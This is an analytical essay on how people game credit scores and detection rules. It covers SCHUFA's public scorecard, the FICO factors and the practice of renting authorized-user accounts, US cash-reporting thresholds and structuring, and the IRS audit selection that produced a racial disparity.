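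The two inquiry criteria are worth 216 points, and people can change them faster than any others. SCHUFA counts all account and card applications within 28 days as one. Someone who applies in January, March and May gets 0 points, but would get 82 for making the same three applications within a fortnight. SCHUFA openly recommends applying within a limited period for this reason. The rule protects people who compare offers, whom the old scores penalised for each inquiry. But it also helps someone in financial trouble who applies to ten banks in a fortnight because each one refuses her, since her applications count as one, just as a careful shopper's do.

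Inquiries from outside banking are harder to control. A customer can avoid the check that a shop might run before letting her pay later by paying at once. But SCHUFA points out that each company decides for itself whether to run a check, and may do so because a customer is new or has ordered unusually often. Anyone who wants all 99 points can wait for old inquiries to expire. Waiting doesn't make her better able to pay, but it is easier for people who don't need credit, so the criterion is somewhat harder to game than it looks.

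The four criteria for instalment loans and revolving credit are worth 182 points. Borrowing less often can raise these points and also make repayment more likely. But borrowers can also gain points without reducing their debt, because the score ignores amounts. For example, SCHUFA advises people to take one large loan instead of several small ones. One payment may be easier to keep track of, but that is a modest benefit.

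The points for the remaining term could even encourage a riskier choice. A loan of €12,000 costs about €143 a month over seven years, before interest, and about €333 over three. The three-year loan gets all 61 points, while the seven-year loan starts with 0. A borrower with little to spare each month might be safer with the lower payments. Choosing a shorter loan doesn't necessarily make a particular borrower safer, though SCHUFA may well be right that people with long loans default more often on average.

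SCHUFA also gives 19 points for a repaid instalment loan, compared with 9 for never having had one. A person could take out a tiny loan and repay it to gain the extra 10 points. But she would have 0 points for credit status until she repaid it, and she would lose points for twelve months because the loan was new, so this hardly seems worth the trouble.

SCHUFA gives 55 points for a property loan and 0 points for having none. Hardly anybody would buy a house to raise their credit score, but the points rely on the bank's judgement, since SCHUFA explains that the bank has already checked such borrowers thoroughly. As a side effect, a homeowner who makes her last mortgage payment should lose 55 points under the published steps, and someone who guarantees a relative's mortgage gains 55 points for taking on a risk.

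The remaining 38 points come from an identity check, which banks have to carry out when they open an account. SCHUFA adds them automatically once a bank has reported the check. The check can help show that the applicant is who she says she is, but it doesn't improve her finances.

### The cost of rewarding long histories

The criteria that are hardest to game also give people the least ability to improve their scores. For example, a hypothetical 22-year-old who has just moved out scores 737, while the tenant who has lived in her flat for 20 years scores 927. The 22-year-old has had a current account with an overdraft for four years, has no credit card or loans, and has never missed a payment. The 190-point gap comes entirely from the address, the card and the bank contract. Although SCHUFA doesn't use her age, she is too young to have held a credit card for ten years.

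SCHUFA replied to such criticism by saying that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a score in the classes "good" or "excellent". The invented 22-year-old's score of 737 counts as good, but one credit card application would lower it by 59 points to 678, which is in the class below.

Older people can lose points for sensible decisions too. Suppose a woman's only bank contract is a current account she has held for 20 years, and she switches to a cheaper bank. On SCHUFA's scale for bank contracts, the old account got 69 points and the new one gets 0. She loses another 35 points if this is her first application in a year. If the closed account no longer counts, she loses 104 points in total, compared with 112 for a default she had settled two years ago.

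She can avoid most of this loss by keeping the old account open and paying its fees. That would be a form of gaming, since SCHUFA would no longer learn anything from the account about how she manages her money. vzbv reports that SCHUFA says it is working on a solution for people who switch contracts, but data protection rules make this harder by limiting how long it may use data on ended contracts.

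### Complaints and SCHUFA's figures

From March to May 2026, advice centres across Germany sent the consumer federation vzbv detailed accounts of consumers' complaints about the new score. The federation published its analysis on 18 June. It chose especially striking cases and warns against inferring from them how common the problems are. The cases still show what kinds of problems remain after a company publishes its formula.

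Many people complained that their score had fallen even though their finances hadn't changed. One man with more than €300,000 in available cash and no debts had a score of 695. His score is consistent with the published criteria, none of which counts savings, but that doesn't make it seem any more reasonable to him.

Some people could not find out why they had dropped a class. The day after the launch, a consumer in Saxony complained that people couldn't see which factors had caused the change or how to improve their scores. The points table shows how to improve a score, but it doesn't show what caused the change, because SCHUFA published the new formula and not the old one. A person can account for every point she has now, but she can't compare them with the calculation that had put her in a higher class the week before.

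Some complaints were about mistakes in the data. One man said SCHUFA had the wrong start date for his address, and he could not find out where it had come from. Publication helped him, because he might never have known that the date mattered if the formula had been secret. But he said SCHUFA would correct the date only if he paid for an official certificate of registration.

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that 83 percent of consumers stayed in the same score class, 9 percent moved up and 8 percent moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". If those shares hold for all 68 million people in its files, more than five million dropped a class, so the company's figures are compatible with the complaints.

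For many consumers, the new score doesn't matter much yet. About a quarter of SCHUFA's business customers had switched to it by March 2026, and the company expected half to do so by the end of the year. Banks need their supervisor's approval before they can switch, and the old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Until then, a consumer can check her new score by adding up the points, then go to a bank that still uses the old, secret one. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia told Jäger that this made the new procedure opaque after all.

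### Accuracy and score coaching

SCHUFA says that the new score predicts defaults with high accuracy and that tests by its business customers confirmed this. Huertas repeats this without giving figures and advises lenders to check for themselves whether twelve criteria are enough, since the reduction from 250 may have made the score less predictive. The 83 percent figure shows only that the new score usually agrees with the old one, not how well it predicts defaults.

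Even good test results wouldn't settle whether people can game the score. Companies began testing it in April 2025, almost a year before the public scorecard's official launch, so the people scored in early tests must have been largely unaware of how many points a credit card was worth. A fair test would compare the score's accuracy before and after March 2026, which would take time because borrowers default months or years after taking out a loan.

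SCHUFA gives tips on raising credit scores, and a website called *Your credit score, finally understandable* offers free suggestions and a forecast for the next 24 months. The site's existence shows that someone expects demand for such advice, but it is not evidence that anyone has misled a lender. Much of the likely advice, such as keeping old accounts and spacing out purchases, would also be slow to work.

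SCHUFA had already reduced the weight of inquiries, which it says made up 40 percent of its old bank score and make up around 20 percent of the new one. The published formula gives them 216 of 999 points, or just under 22 percent. Inquiries are the easiest part of the score to manage, so the lower weight probably limits the damage from publishing the formula, although the company attributes the change to the growth of online shopping.

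### The new law and the question of addresses

Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act has regulated credit scoring in Germany since November 2026. According to vzbv, it is the country's first comprehensive legal basis for scoring and makes the requirements for transparency, comprehensibility and the choice of data more specific. People still enforce their individual rights under the GDPR. *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026), by the law firm Noerr, reports that parliament added the section to a consumer credit Act it passed on 17 April 2026.

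Germany needed a new provision because the EU court's 2023 ruling had cast doubt on the old one, section 31. A first draft of the new provision, section 37a, lapsed in the previous parliament. In its 2024 comments on that draft, vzbv asked for the law to require companies to reveal how they weight the five most important criteria. SCHUFA has since published the points for all twelve of its criteria.

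The use of addresses was more contentious. Section 31 had banned only scores that a company calculated from address data alone. The 2024 draft and a new draft in February 2026 both banned address data altogether. Bitkom (2026), the association of the German digital industry, asked lawmakers to insert the word "exclusively", which would have restored the narrower ban. It also objected to a complete ban on using age and sex, arguing that these can help expose identity fraud.

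Bitkom's wording would have let SCHUFA keep its 94 points for the age of an address, since they are one criterion among twelve. A complete ban would remove them only if the length of time someone has lived at an address counts as address data. vzbv's main argument for the ban was that a person who always pays can get a worse score because her neighbours don't. That is a good objection to scoring people by street or postcode, but it doesn't apply to SCHUFA's criterion, which depends on how long the person herself has lived at her address.

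In 2024 vzbv also made a more relevant argument for keeping bank-account and social-media data out of credit scores. It said that people who knew or guessed how a bureau used the data would change their behaviour, for instance by avoiding certain shops or hiding a hobby. It was less concerned about people fooling the lender than about a score governing how they lived. A public scorecard based on ordinary financial facts can have the same effect. In the 2026 complaints, consumers said they felt forced to think about their score before switching to a cheaper provider.

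## US credit scores: known factors, secret weights

FICO, an American company formerly called Fair Isaac, discloses less about its credit score than SCHUFA, which publishes its points table. FICO publishes the kinds of information that affect the score and roughly how much each kind matters, but not the formula. Payment history has 35% of the weight, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, new credit 10% and the mix of credit types 10%. Nearly all US lenders use the score, which normally runs from 300 to 850.

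Nobody can calculate a score from these percentages. FICO's consumer guide, *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, says the importance of each group of factors varies from one person to another. A model that staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, built to imitate commercial ones suggests one reason. According to *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010), the model first sorts people into three groups: those with two or fewer accounts, those with serious payment problems, and everyone else. Each group has its own scorecard, so the same fact can be worth more points to one person than to another.

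Adding a spotless old account to a person's file can lower their credit score. When the three economists simulated this, about 1% of the scores fell. Many of the people whose scores fell had moved from the scorecard for short files to the one for people with payment problems, where their record looked worse. A borrower who knew only the five percentages could not have predicted this.

### What a borrower can do about each factor

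Payment history carries the most weight, and the obvious way to raise a score on it is to pay on time. Lenders want borrowers to do this, even if they do it only for the score. Automatic payments count as real improvement too, since the lender gets its money on the due date.

The amounts owed are easier to manipulate. Experian's *What's the Most Important Factor of Your Credit Score?* says this category covers a person's total debt and the share of her card limits she is using. It explains that heavy use may be a sign of financial strain and recommends staying below 10% on each card. As Lipton pointed out, a borrower can lower that share just by getting a higher limit. She can also pay down a balance shortly before she applies for a loan, and doing so may be improvement, gaming or neither.

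Three hypothetical borrowers, each with a $5,000 card limit, apply for a loan. The first puts $2,000 on her card every month and pays the bill in full, but her bank reports the balance before she pays, so her file shows 40% of her limit in use. She pays $1,600 a few days early, which lowers the figure to 8%. She was never in difficulty, so the lower figure is arguably more accurate. The second has owed $4,000 for years. She borrows $3,600 from her brother, pays the card down to 8%, gets her loan and then runs the card up again to repay him. The third also owed $4,000 but pays off $3,600 with a bonus and keeps the balance low from then on. All three files show 8% on the day they apply.

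The length of a credit history is as hard to fake with one's own accounts as under SCHUFA's scorecard, though people can keep open an old card they no longer need. The new-credit factor counts recent inquiries and account openings. Someone who puts off applying for a card may be a safer borrower if she doesn't need it, but not if she is only waiting for her mortgage to go through, because she will then take on the same debts in a different order.

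Credit mix covers cards, shop accounts, instalment loans, finance company accounts and mortgages. Taking out a small loan only to add another type of credit is gaming. It is hardly more worthwhile than under SCHUFA's scorecard, because the loan also counts as new credit and credit mix carries only about 10% of the weight.

Secret weights do little to prevent any of this. A borrower who knows that a lower balance helps can lower it without knowing how many points she will gain. The secrecy matters more when the method costs money, because she can't tell in advance whether it is worth the price. Still, some companies sold an expensive method in the 2000s.

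### Renting a stranger's credit history

A credit card holder can add another person to her account as an authorized user, who may spend on the card but isn't legally liable for the debt. Parents do this to help their children build a credit record, because the card's whole history appears in the authorized user's file, including the years before she joined. Avery and colleagues describe how companies began selling authorized-user status to strangers in 2007. A customer paid a company a fee, and the company gave a share to a cardholder who agreed to add her. The customer received neither a card nor the account number, so she couldn't spend anything. Industry sources put the fee at $1,000 to $2,000 and the cardholder's earnings at about $200 a month.

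This is gaming in the strict sense, since a stranger's payments don't show how the customer will pay. An old card with a low balance and no missed payments could also help the customer in all three of the heaviest factor groups, which together make up 80% of the rough weights.

The companies were taking advantage of a rule against sex discrimination. In the 1970s women complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts in the husband's name alone. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its ban on discrimination in lending, therefore requires lenders to report accounts on which a spouse is an authorized user and, when that history is available, to consider it if the spouse applies for credit. But lenders generally reported all authorized users without marking which were spouses, so scoring models couldn't distinguish spouses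 from children or from strangers who had paid to be added.

In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts, but it reversed this decision the following year. American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update* reports that several banks had objected because they relied on the score to meet the spouse rule. They told the company they wouldn't use FICO 08 if it left these accounts out, since they would have to find another way to consider them.

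However, the law did not forbid a score that ignored authorized-user accounts. VantageScore, a rival score owned by the three big credit bureaus, had excluded them since its launch, and its chief executive argued that lenders who used it complied with the law equally well. The law required lenders to consider a spouse's history, but many had in effect relied on FICO's formula to do this for them.

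FICO 08 therefore counted authorized users again but gave them a much smaller boost. Under older versions, according to American Banker, joining the account of someone with a better record could add as much as 400 points. According to FICO's *Fair Isaac Innovation Will Restore Authorized User Accounts*, the new method would limit tampering while still benefiting spouses and other genuine users. But Tom Quinn, the company's head of scoring, told American Banker that the score still could not identify family members, and that the change would also limit the gains of up to 50 million people with a legitimate reason to be on someone else's account. Giving less weight to a feature that is easy to alter is a common remedy, which researchers later tested in Kenya, but it usually disadvantages honest people too.

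### What the Federal Reserve economists measured

Avery and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, wanted to measure how much a rented account could raise a credit score. They would have preferred to test a score that lenders used, but lenders' models were kept secret to prevent gaming, and none was available to them. They instead used the Federal Reserve's imitation of such a score on 232,467 credit files from June 2003. To each file they added one card dating from March 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no late payments.

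The model scores people from 0 to 100 by their rank in the population, and one point equals roughly five FICO points. The average gain was 6.9 points, or about 35 FICO points. It was 22.4 points, or about 112 FICO points, for people whose oldest account was less than two years old. The extra card moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers, the group with the lowest scores, into a higher class.

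| Subprime borrowers | Share that moved to a higher class |
|---|---|
| All | 27.9% |
| With two or fewer accounts of their own | 50.4% |
| With two or more late payments in the past two years | 7.9% |

Renting an account therefore hides a short credit history much better than a bad one. FICO's studies also suggest this. Duque-Ribeiro's *FICO assists FTC in case against credit repair organization* describes a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, brought against RCA Credit Services, which had claimed that rented accounts would invariably raise its customers' scores into the 700s. A FICO scientist testified that in simulations this rarely happened quickly for people who started with low scores, and RCA lost. However, the trial was about RCA's false promise. Experian's *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?* notes that no law forbids paying to become an authorized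 user, although a lender could treat a loan obtained with an inflated score as fraud.

The Federal Reserve figures are close to an upper limit because the economists chose an unusually good card. The economists also could not estimate how many people rented accounts, and FICO could not filter those accounts out, because a rented account looks like any other in the data.

The economists then tested the simplest remedy, which was to rebuild the model without authorized-user accounts, and compared how well the two versions predicted whether people would repay new debts. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the share of bad payers who fall below it and the share of good payers who do. Removing the accounts lowered the statistic only from 57.1 to 57.0 percentage points overall, but from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with two or fewer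 accounts. A parent's or husband's card is useful evidence about someone with little credit history of her own, but people like her also gain the most from renting a place on a stranger's card. Lenders therefore can't prevent this gaming by ignoring the accounts without losing some information about the people they know least about.

The files date from 2003, four years before companies began renting out places on accounts. They show how informative these accounts were when nearly everyone on them was there for ordinary reasons. Each rented place would have made the accounts less informative.

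The study also suggests that the spouse rule had become less important to the women it was written for. Married women and married men had almost the same number of accounts in their own right, 16.69 and 16.72 on average. Among married women who were authorized users, the rebuilt model lowered the average score by only 0.28 points. But dropping authorized-user accounts would most hurt women whose only credit history is their husband's card, and these averages can obscure the effect on them.

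### Scores that look at many months

The three borrowers who each showed 8% look different if the score covers more than one month. FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0 both use trended data, which means they follow a borrower's balances over time instead of looking at a single point (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*).

The companies don't publish how they combine the months. If they used a plain six-month average, a borrower who changed her balance for only one month would move the average by a sixth of the change.

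| Borrower | Card use on the day she applies | Average over the past six months | Six-month average half a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full every month, early this once | 8% | 35% | 40% |
| Borrows from her brother for a month | 8% | 68% | 80% |
| Pays off the debt for good | 8% | 68% | 8% |

With a 24-month average, the borrower with the helpful brother would still show 77% when she applied. To lower that figure to 8%, she would have to keep her balance low for two years, and by then she would no longer be gaming the score. But a longer record also delays the reward for real improvement, because on the day they apply, the average doesn't separate the woman who has paid off her debt for good from the one who has hidden hers for a month. And the first borrower, who always pays in full, still looks like a fairly heavy user unless the model also includes how much she pays each month.

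Trended data offers less protection against rented accounts, because an old card with years of low balances looks as good over 24 months as it does in a snapshot.

Mortgage lenders have been slow to adopt these scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders, long accepted only Classic FICO. The versions they use are older than FICO 08, so they also lack its reduced boost for authorized users. In April 2026 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), announced the first new mortgage scores in decades (*Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition*, 2026). A pilot of VantageScore 4.0 with up to 50 lenders began in May, and in September the agency opened the score to all lenders (Once, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*, 2026). That month, 37% of conventional applications in Fannie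 Mae's underwriting software included a VantageScore 4.0.

FICO 10T will take longer. The FHFA plans a pilot for December 2027, a limited rollout for April 2028 and general use from September 2028, when it will retire Classic FICO (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). These target dates may change. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for many first-time buyers, will accept both newer scores from January 2027. Outside the mortgage market, VantageScore released version 5.0 in July 2026, which also uses trended data.

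Until Classic FICO is retired, a month of low balances can still help borrowers with lenders that use it. The choice of scores also creates a new way to get a better result without changing anything. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described to the magazine *Mortgage Professional America* borrowers with, say, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have aligned their pricing for the two scores, so a higher number can mean a cheaper loan. Another executive gave the example of half a percentage point in fees, which is $1,500 on a $300,000 mortgage. Using the higher score corrects a mistake if the lower one was wrong about the borrower, but a lender that always uses the higher score will also pick up errors that favour the applicant.

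Outsiders can now check how accurate the new scores are without seeing the formulas. In July 2026 Fannie Mae (2026) published FICO 10T scores for loans it had acquired between about April 2013 and September 2025, and anyone who registers can compare the scores with what happened to the loans. This transparency is useful, but the data, like the early tests of SCHUFA's score, can't show whether FICO 10T resists gaming, because the lenders behind those mortgages used Classic FICO.

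### The reasons a lender must give for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also gives refused applicants a right to the specific main reasons for the lender's decision, either in the refusal letter or on request. A lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Amendments to the Act added this requirement in the 1970s, and it did not deter lenders from using scores. Fortney, a lawyer who worked for the retailer JC Penney at the time, told a congressional committee that companies like Fair Isaac were offering scores as a way to comply with the new law.

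A points table makes it fairly easy to find the reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those averages are 70 points for payment history, 45 for card balances and 15 for account age, and a refused applicant has 60, 20 and 10. She is 25 points behind on balances, 10 on payment history and 5 on account age, so the lender would name balances first. The commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

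Such a letter explains one decision without making the rule transparent. It doesn't have to tell the applicant how many points she lost, or how much she would have to reduce her balances to get the loan. The lender doesn't need to say why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The letter does tell her which factors to work on, but she chooses how. If it names a short credit history, she can wait a few years or look for an account to rent.

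Complex models make the reasons harder to identify, because the effect of one feature may depend on hundreds of others. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the Act for many lenders, issued a circular saying that the law makes no exception for complex models. A lender cannot use a model for credit decisions if the model is too complicated for the lender to give accurate and specific reasons. The bureau also warned that lenders using software to estimate the reasons after the fact (what Lipton calls post-hoc explanation) must be able to check that the estimates are accurate.

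A second circular, in 2023, dealt with the regulation's sample form, which lists common reasons for a refusal. Lenders must not tick the closest reason on the list if the real one is different. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should say which purchases counted against her.

The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, and the circulars set out the bureau's reading of that law. The duty limits how far lenders can use complexity to prevent gaming. An American lender may keep its formula secret, but it may not use a model so opaque that the lender can't explain its refusals.

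### Does seeing the score change behaviour?

People who see their own score might respond by paying their bills, or by looking for tricks to raise it. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, tested the effect of seeing the score in a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers. Late payment is common in the United States, where lenders charge a late fee on about one in five consumer credit accounts every quarter.

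The borrowers were customers of Sallie Mae, a private student lender that let them see their FICO scores for free on its website. Sallie Mae emailed one group every quarter to say that the score was available, and the researchers compared this group with a control group that didn't get the emails. According to Sallie Mae, the people it emailed were 65% more likely to look at their scores over the two-year study.

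The emails produced a statistically significant drop in late payments and rise in FICO scores. The drop in late payments is better evidence of improvement because it reflects how borrowers treated their lenders, while a higher score could also have come from a well-timed card payment. But with so many participants, the researchers could detect even a small effect, so statistical significance doesn't show that the emails made much difference to a typical borrower.

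Sallie Mae's announcement also reported that customers who checked their scores often were less likely to pay late. That comparison is weaker, because careful people may be more likely to check their scores. Comparing the emailed group with the control group avoids this problem.

Nobody in the experiment learned FICO's formula, so the results can't show what would happen if the company published it. The emails may have worked by correcting borrowers' beliefs about their own credit. In a survey, borrowers who had received them were less likely to overestimate their scores. Someone who learns that her credit is worse than she thought has a reason to pay the next bill on time, even if she doesn't know how many points that is worth.

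## Cash reports and tax audits in the United States

The United States uses two kinds of rules to find people who launder money or hide income. The rule that tells banks when to report a cash transaction is public, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, keeps secret most of its rules for choosing which tax returns to audit.

### A public line at $10,000

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, including smaller ones that total more than that in a single day. The reports help investigators find the proceeds of crime and untaxed income. Because the threshold is public, a customer who wants to avoid a report can split a large sum into smaller transactions. The threshold would have been hard to keep secret because every bank teller has to know it, so Congress made this splitting, called structuring, a crime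 in itself.

According to *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the government must prove that a person accused of structuring split transactions, knew that banks have to report large ones, and intended to avoid a report. The money doesn't have to come from a crime. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the person must also have known that structuring was illegal, but Congress then removed this condition by deleting the word "willfully" from the statute.

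The law therefore punishes more than gaming in the strict sense. Someone who splits up drug money hides what the reports exist to detect. A shopkeeper who splits up honest takings because she dislikes forms has no crime to hide, but she has also broken the law, because the offence is manipulating the proxy.

Transactions below $10,000 can still be reported. Banks must also report activity that might point to money laundering, tax evasion or another crime, and they are not allowed to tell the customer. Anthony (2026), a critic of the Bank Secrecy Act at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained to a House committee that banks file such reports because a transaction was below $10,000 or because they are unsure where the money came from. These reports make the public threshold harder to game, but because they are confidential, honest customers can't correct mistaken suspicions.

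### The cost of punishing avoidance

The law against structuring made it easy for the IRS's criminal investigators to seize money. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, they seized assets worth $130.6 million in cases based mainly on structuring. They used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property without convicting the owner of a crime.

TIGTA examined a random sample of these cases from the first three years and could determine the source of the money in 278. In 252 of them, or 91%, it found no evidence that the money came from crime or had any link to illegal activity other than the structuring. Investigators established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government permanently took $17.1 million.

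Most of the owners had avoided the reports on purpose. In 141 of the 229 interviews that the inspector general reviewed, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted to keeping below the threshold. But others had ordinary reasons for their deposits. For example, a shop whose insurance limits how much cash it can hold has to go to the bank before it reaches that limit, so its deposits can look just like those of someone avoiding reports. Owners offered reasonable explanations like this in 54 cases, and the inspector general could confirm that agents had considered them in only 11 of those.

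Agents held 210 of the 229 interviews after seizing the money, so in those cases the judges who approved the warrants had not heard what the owners had to say. Only one of the 252 owners with legal money took her case as far as a ruling, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The agencies involved also had a financial interest in seizures. By September 2015, the government had approved $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from the 2012–2015 seizures for state and local agencies.

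In the cases reviewed, agents who relied on patterns of transactions mostly seized money they could not connect to any other crime. But the 91% figure doesn't establish that nine in ten people who structure their deposits are otherwise honest. Where investigators found drug trafficking, they may have based the seizure on that crime, which would have kept the case out of this sample. They also rarely referred structuring cases for a tax audit, so some owners may have hidden income without anyone noticing.

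The IRS replied that the law allowed these seizures whatever the source of the money. The inspector general accepted this but pointed out that the forfeiture programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises. The IRS had already announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Investigations with such seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 the year after. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 put a similar limit on IRS seizures into law, but structuring is still a crime.

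A government that penalizes gaming can keep its rule public, but it then has to find out why people behaved as they did. A bank statement can't show their reasons, just as a count of incidents can't show why a police officer is holding back.

Lawmakers and banks want to raise the threshold. ICBA (2025), an association of community banks, says the threshold has not changed since 1972. Prices have risen more than sevenfold since then, so the rule now covers many more ordinary payments. The U.S. House's *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2025), which a committee sent to the full House in March 2026, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The U.S. Senate's *S. 3017* (2025) would raise it to the same amount.

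In September 2026 the Treasury was still considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). It was also considering whether to take into account how long a bank has known a customer, which is hard to fake quickly, like the age of an account in a credit score. The same month, the government made its rule stricter near the Mexican border. Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

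### Why the IRS hides its audit rules

The IRS audits only about one individual tax return in 200. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways the agency chooses which returns to audit, including simple rules, staff reviews, and risk scores from statistical models. Under section 6103 of the tax code, the IRS may withhold its selection standards if it determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. It has disclosed some details, including that it uses child custody and birth records to check claims for children, and that it doesn't consider taxpayers' race or where they live.

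The case for secrecy is stronger in tax audits than in credit scoring. A borrower who knows how a lender scores her can use that to become a safer customer. An honest taxpayer only needs to know the tax law, which is public. The audit formula would be most useful to people who intend to misreport, and they supply much of the evidence themselves. If a dishonest taxpayer knew which entries on her return raised her score, she could change them without becoming more honest. More than 95% of taxpayers use a professional preparer or guided software, so one dishonest preparer who knew the formula could use it for hundreds of clients.

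The IRS can also test its scores without publishing them. In each year from 2010 to 2014, it drew roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns at random and checked them almost line by line. A taxpayer can't avoid such an audit by keeping her score low. If cheats learned to game the score, the random audits would find more underreporting among returns with low scores. To run the same test, a bank would have to lend to people it expected to default.

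But random audits can only show how well a score finds the kind of error the agency chose to target, not whether that was the right kind to target. The IRS's choice had consequences that its audit rules did not reveal.

### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included economists from the Treasury and the IRS, estimated it for about 148 million returns from 2014. They used each main filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents, to calculate the probability that the filer was Black.

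Suppose 12% of all taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. This taxpayer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in the taxpayer's block group. The method multiplies the odds by 3, 2 and 4, which gives a probability of about 77%. This assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't quite true, but the team got similar results using neighbourhoods alone.

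A probability of 77% does not determine how to count the person. For example, two neighbourhoods of equal size could be 80% and 20% Black, with audit rates of 1% and 0.4% respectively. If everyone within a neighbourhood faces the same risk, the overall rates are 0.88% for Black taxpayers and 0.52% for others, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. If race accounts for the whole difference between the neighbourhoods, the rates are 1.2% and 0.2%, a gap of 1 percentage point.

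Elzayn and colleagues calculated the gap both ways and treated the results as lower and upper limits. To check that the true gap should lie between them, they used the records of about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to voters in North Carolina, where the voter register includes self-reported race.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. At the lower estimate, the audit rates were 1.24% and 0.43%. The gap was largest among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to workers on low and middle incomes that is larger for those with children. The IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit, but this explained only part of the gap. Among claimants, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as others.

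### What the IRS chose to look for

Computers select most EITC audits without human review or data on race, so the higher audit rate for Black taxpayers was unlikely to come from officials deliberately picking them. Black claimants also had a higher audit rate than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain the gap.

The main EITC audit programme looks for people who claim too much in credits and gives less weight to people who underpay by hiding income. To see how much this choice mattered, Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other ways of selecting the same share of EITC claimants, 1.45%. They trained one model to predict overclaimed credits and another to predict all underreported tax. They also calculated what would happen if the IRS knew the true amounts in advance. The table gives their lower estimates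 of the racial gap.

| How the IRS selects EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest true underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

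Changing what the model predicts reverses the gap. The largest credit overclaims usually involve a child the claimant had no right to claim. Such mistakes were more common among Black claimants. The study suggests this is partly because Black Americans are less likely to be married, and the rules can stop a person from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if she helps support the child. The largest amounts of underreported tax mostly come from people with business income who hide so much of it that they appear poor enough for the credit. This group is disproportionately non-Black.

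The prediction model seems to widen the gap, since the audit rates are further apart when based on predicted overclaims than on true ones. One possible reason is that the available records, such as those on child custody, predict mistakes less well for some groups than for others.

The IRS has a practical reason to concentrate on credits. An audit costs it about $370 if the EITC return has substantial business income and about $23 if it doesn't, because the agency can handle the simpler cases by mail. If it selected by total underreporting, 93% of the audited claimants would have substantial business income, up from 3%. The average return it selected would contain about $10,200 of underreported tax, compared with $6,000 under the credit model. But each audit would cost roughly ten times as much, so on a fixed budget the IRS would audit far fewer claimants and probably find less in total.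 The cheaper audits also place burdens on claimants that don't appear in the agency's budget. The IRS usually holds back a claimant's refund until the audit is over, and it generally refuses the credit if she doesn't reply to its letter in time.

The study's first version, in January 2023, led Democratic lawmakers and academics to press the IRS for changes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. That May the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. In September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the EITC and similar credits. Fewer audits would shrink the gap in percentage points, but Black claimants could still be about three times as likely as other claimants to be audited if the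 IRS kept selecting returns the same way. Researchers would need to repeat the study with newer returns to find out whether that has changed.

### Could outsiders have found the gap?

To find the gap, researchers needed to know whom the IRS had audited, along with names and addresses from which to estimate race, but they did not need the formula. The formula alone would probably have been misleading, because a reader would have found no mention of race and might have concluded that the system treated everyone alike.

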